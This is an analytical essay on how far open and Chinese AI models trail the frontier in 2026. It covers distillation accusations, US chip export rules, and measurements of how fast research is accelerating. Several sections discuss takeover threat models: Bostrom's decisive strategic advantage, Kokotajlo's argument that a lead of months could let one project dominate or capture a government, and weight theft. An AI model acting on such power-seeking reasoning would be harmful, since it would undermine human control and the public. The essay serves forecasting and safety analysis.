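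Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists mostly of accusations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, which it attributed to its own improvements to the model's design. The dates partly support Moonshot, because Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for only five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's output only near the end of training, though it could have used older Claude models for much longer. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

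There is better evidence from when the leaders tightened their defences. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin passed on a similar account of Moonshot, which had reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. If both accounts are right, distillation was still saving followers significant time in late 2026. But both come from unnamed sources, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much of any follower's progress depends on distillation.

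Moonshot's switch also shows that the defence is weaker when several closed companies are near the front, because a follower needs only one of them to be easy to copy.

### Lambert's "perpetual catch-up"

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in February 2026 that every four to six months a new open model causes a stir and people decide that the gap with closed models has never been smaller. He thought the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely continue, with a lag of six to nine months. In his account, the best closed models keep making new and valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks cheap. This is close to the steady state in Nelson and Phelps's theory, although he didn't refer to it.

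Lambert was surprised that the gap was not growing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power, data and money than the companies that release open models, and many people had expected this to widen the lead. He suggested that the reason might be the logarithmic relation between computation and performance.

That suggestion can explain why the lag is steady, but not why it is so short. Suppose performance depends only on computation, and everyone's computation grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's figure for training. A follower with half the leader's computation is then six months behind, because the leader had that amount six months ago. A follower with a tenth is 20 months behind. Each lag stays constant as long as the ratio does. But if the leaders' advantage is close to tenfold, a lag of six months means that followers make up more than a year through something other than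 computation. The obvious candidate is copying, along with more efficient training.

Lambert thought distillation probably explained a large part of the catch-up but would matter less in future, since models now learn more from practice and less from imitating a teacher. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he called distillation "not a panacea" and predicted that changes to it, such as new regulation, would not decide the balance between open and closed models. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests he may have underrated distillation's importance, at least for Z.ai.

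He also expected the American companies to pull clearly ahead eventually, because they can train on the problems that customers bring to their agents every day. A follower cannot get that data from a benchmark or a published paper. He expected Chinese developers of open models to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. In the equation, he was predicting a smaller $\varphi$. There was no sign of this yet in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a few months later with an unusually short lag. Lambert thought the way for open models to win was fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in the cost of training, which would be a leapfrog of the kind that Brezis and colleagues described.

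### Chips and the next round of models

Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but until recently they could rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule against this. Its export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work between connected sites. Data centres that already provide this much computing power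 to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). That was plenty in early 2025. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, which 750 chips could supply in eight days. R1's extra training took about as many hours on similar chips. Assuming the same rental price per hour, pretraining V3 would have taken 750 chips about five months. The leading open models of 2026 are much larger, and a company limited to 750 chips could not train one fast enough to compete.

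Moonshot depends on rented chips more than most AI companies do. It has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

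Longer gaps between releases could increase the lag substantially, even if Moonshot's models were as competitive as ever on the day they came out. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its weights came out. For a user who relies on Moonshot's major models, the average lag is that initial lag plus half the interval between releases, or about six months with a new model every six months and about nine with one every 12. In the second case, the lag would reach about 15 months just before each new release.

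The doubling is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot is trying to avoid it. It has rented more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but the rule applies to data centres worldwide, and one source doubted that Chinese computing power could fill the gap. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a report cited in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). Smaller updates between major models can help, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did three months after K3.

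Other developers may be less exposed. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which Z.ai says performs like a model three or four times that size. Even so, the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. American companies that release open models don't face the restriction, but the best of those models, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind the closed frontier when it came out in December.

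## Whether a steady lead of months could be decisive

A four-month lead is short in most industries, but it could be very large if AI started to improve many times faster than it does now. Some people think a company four months ahead at that point could end up dominating everyone else.

The argument goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom called a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it gives a project strengths "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not the project uses them. He thought a project could gain such an advantage if its lead was long compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

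If the leading project is four months ahead and the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes a month before its nearest rival begins. With the same lead and a ten-year takeoff, the rival begins when the leader is only a thirtieth of the way through. Bostrom expected a takeoff of days or weeks to leave one project in front, and a takeoff of decades to produce several projects of similar strength. A takeoff of months or years could produce either result.

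### Kokotajlo's argument for slower takeoffs

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that even a fairly gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He started from a forecast by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who hold this view tend to assume that many companies and countries would advance together. Kokotajlo disagreed, for these reasons:

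1. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world in technology could probably have conquered it.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks in proportion, to somewhere between three years and 0.3 years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. A project could keep such a lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

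As one example of the first step, Kokotajlo pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships had arrived. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, and he put this down to leaks. Rivals had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas an AI company would need to guard its secrets for only a few years.

By this calculation, the lags of early 2026 are long enough to matter. Four months would equal 30 years of the Industrial Revolution if progress were 90 times as fast as it was then, and six months would if it were 60 times as fast. Both speeds are within Christiano's range.

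The main objection in the comments was that a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it can buy less computing power and falls behind companies that sell and reinvest. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years. A company can also sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI did much the same with o1 when it sold the answers and hid the raw chain of thought. DeepSeek still matched o1-preview in 130 days, so this kind of secrecy can be weak protection.

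Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government and might instead gain control of it through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery".

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that his fourth step was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He thought none of his critics had noticed this mistake.

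Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year. The project is a year ahead. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, the rivals need only about five weeks to find those 100 ideas. To stay a year ahead, the project would need 1,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

Whether a steady lead of months could be decisive depends on what makes progress accelerate. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. If one car enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, so the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

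He concluded that a widely shared takeoff tends to erode leads automatically, and that his original argument had failed. He still thought a short lead could be enough if a project kept it. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage.

One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and admitted that his model was a bit rough. If the reader was right, a shrinking time lead is less reassuring than it sounds, because the leader could have a larger lead in ideas than before. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and would not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed, but didn't know whether this would be enough to offset the lead's automatic shrinkage.

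### What happens to a four-month lag when progress speeds up

The gap in points is the leader's rate of progress multiplied by the lag, so when the rate rises, the gap has to grow or the lag has to shrink. The table shows what happens if one of them stays fixed. It starts from 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, and converts points into task length with the rough rule that 5 points double the length of task a model can complete:

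| Pace of progress | Gap with a four-month lag | Leader's task length compared with follower's | Lag with a 4.7-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 1.9 times | 4 months |
| twice as fast | 9.3 points | 3.6 times | 2 months |
| 12 times as fast | 56 points | about 2,400 times | 10 days |

At 12 times the current pace, four months would bring as much progress as four years do now. A gap of 56 points is roughly the difference between the mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-6 Astra. The task lengths in the last row should not be taken literally, because nobody has tested the rule over anything like that range. But if followers stayed four months behind, their best models would be far weaker than the leader's.

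The lag stays at four months only if the follower speeds up just as the leader did, four months later. That could happen if each company's progress depends mainly on its own latest models.

Followers could speed up sooner if the tools that accelerate research are for sale. Any laboratory that can buy a good coding agent gets some of the benefit on the day it comes out, and an open-weight agent is available even to companies that American suppliers refuse to serve. Better tools could also help followers to copy. In Nelson and Phelps's model of copying, doubling both the leader's growth rate and the followers' rate of copying cuts the lag from 4.2 months to 2.1. If only the leader's growth rate doubles, the lag still falls to 3.3 months, but the leader's task length goes from twice the followers' to three times, so its lead in ability grows.

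The lag could also get longer. Suppose the leader keeps its best systems for its own research and doubles its pace to 28 points a year, while the follower continues at 14. After a year the gap has grown from 4.7 points to 18.7, and the lag has doubled to eight months. Companies already have their models for some time before selling them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 for nearly four months before selling it. If such a model speeds up research, Anthropic benefits that much earlier than anyone else.

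The frontier's pace rose from about 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived, which gives a small test of what happens to the lag when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found an acceleration around that time on three of the four measures it examined, the exception being WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If the gap in points had stayed the same, the lag should have more than halved. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag were 3.5 months for 2023 to late 2025 and four months for early 2026, which fits a constant lag better. But the earlier period includes a year of reasoning models, and the average gap also hardly changed, from 7 points to 8, so this is only slight evidence for a constant lag.

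### Whether progress sped up in 2026

The most direct evidence of faster research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

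In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's chart at 29 points a year. If points on Anthropic's version are about equal to ordinary ECI points, four months at that rate would add almost 10 points, close to the second row of the table. But dprkay suspected that part of the rise was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data well.

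METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than its competitors, as a growing lead would require. METR offered two other explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in redactions Anthropic described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it has discoveries worth hiding from competitors. This is the hoarding Kokotajlo had in mind, but it doesn't show how long the discoveries will stay secret.

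The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, changed its predictions sharply because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, the forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

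If they are right, a lead of a few months could fall in the middle of a takeoff. In one simple model they cite, by the researcher Tom Davidson, superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can keep accelerating progress. A four-month lead would be a third of that time, long enough to matter under Bostrom's argument.

But Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic's doubling shows that extra research labour from AI can speed up progress without an immediate shortage of computing power, though a shortage could still come later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which need more chips however many AI researchers a company has. Getting from twice the old pace to twelve times would require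 the feedback to continue despite both obstacles.

In November, OpenAI published different evidence: its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The text in this case came from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

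Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that ability is rising seven times faster, and the faster fall may not last. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026 with a model codenamed Spud. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human work and then used computing power it already had, so the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result, but gw's explanation seems quite plausible.

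The ECI itself gives weaker signs of acceleration. According to Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra. But a single high score can't show that the slope has changed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for why the ECI shows no break like the one in OpenAI's loss: models may differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering.

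*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, responds to METR's report by separating the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. So each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. If so, METR's doubling is partly due to Anthropic catching up, and AI may be contributing less to research than METR guessed.

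Progress at the leading companies probably sped up during 2026, perhaps to between 1.3 and 2 times the earlier pace, and nothing in the public data comes close to twelve times.

### Why months have not been decisive so far

OpenAI had the best model on the ECI for most of the two years after o1-preview and used it to earn money and do research, but Anthropic overtook it in June 2026. Any advantage OpenAI gained from leading was too small to keep it ahead, let alone give it control over anyone else.

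A decisive lead must also be a lead over everyone, and the closest rivals have been much nearer than the open-weight models. When Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November, OpenAI roughly matched it within eight days. Even if progress were twelve times faster, eight days would bring only about three months of progress at today's pace. But some leads over closed rivals were longer. Anthropic took 47 days to pass GPT-5.5 after its release, and at the faster pace, 47 days would bring a year and a half of progress at today's pace.

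A year and a half might still not be decisive. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, although the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo used this to show that a leader can stay ahead for years despite leaks. It also shows that a country can monopolize an extraordinarily powerful weapon for four years without gaining lasting control of the world. Perhaps the Americans could have taken control and chose not to, in which case their advantage would still have been decisive by Bostrom's definition. But they had few bombs at first, and would still have had to occupy and govern whatever they conquered. An AI company would face similar practical limits, including its dependence on chips, electricity and customers that others could cut off.

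Benchmark scores are a poor measure of those limits and an imperfect guide even to ordinary work. Hong gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Nine extra ECI points may let a model finish tasks more than three times as long, but no one has worked out how many points a company would need to overpower a government or a coalition of rivals. The number might be small if the crucial abilities are hacking and persuasion, and very large if they include building factories and weapons.

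### What o1 and o3 can tell us about faster progress

Followers took 130 to 286 days to match o1-preview, o1 and o3, while people were still doing most of the research. These lags show that, at that pace of research, keeping methods secret does not protect a lead for long. They also cast doubt on Kokotajlo's fourth step, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep these leads and none lasted a year.

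But OpenAI was selling the models that followers copied. Other companies could test them, learn what was possible and sometimes train on their output. A company that expected a takeoff within months might keep its best model private, which would leave followers much less to work from. Outsiders also couldn't calculate the lag, because the private model would have no release date or public score. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss data already include an internal model a further step beyond GPT-6.2.

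The progress that the replicators had to copy was also fairly cheap. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure that stage. DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on the extra training for R1. OpenAI's gains in 2026 came partly from better pretraining, which costs far more, so followers might take longer to match them. The one early sign suggests they might not, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index within about two months.

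Theft could end a lead much faster than replication. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A thief who gets the weights has the same model that day, so the lag on that model falls to almost nothing, however fast research is moving. The thief would still need enough chips to run as many copies as the owner, and China has far fewer of the best chips.
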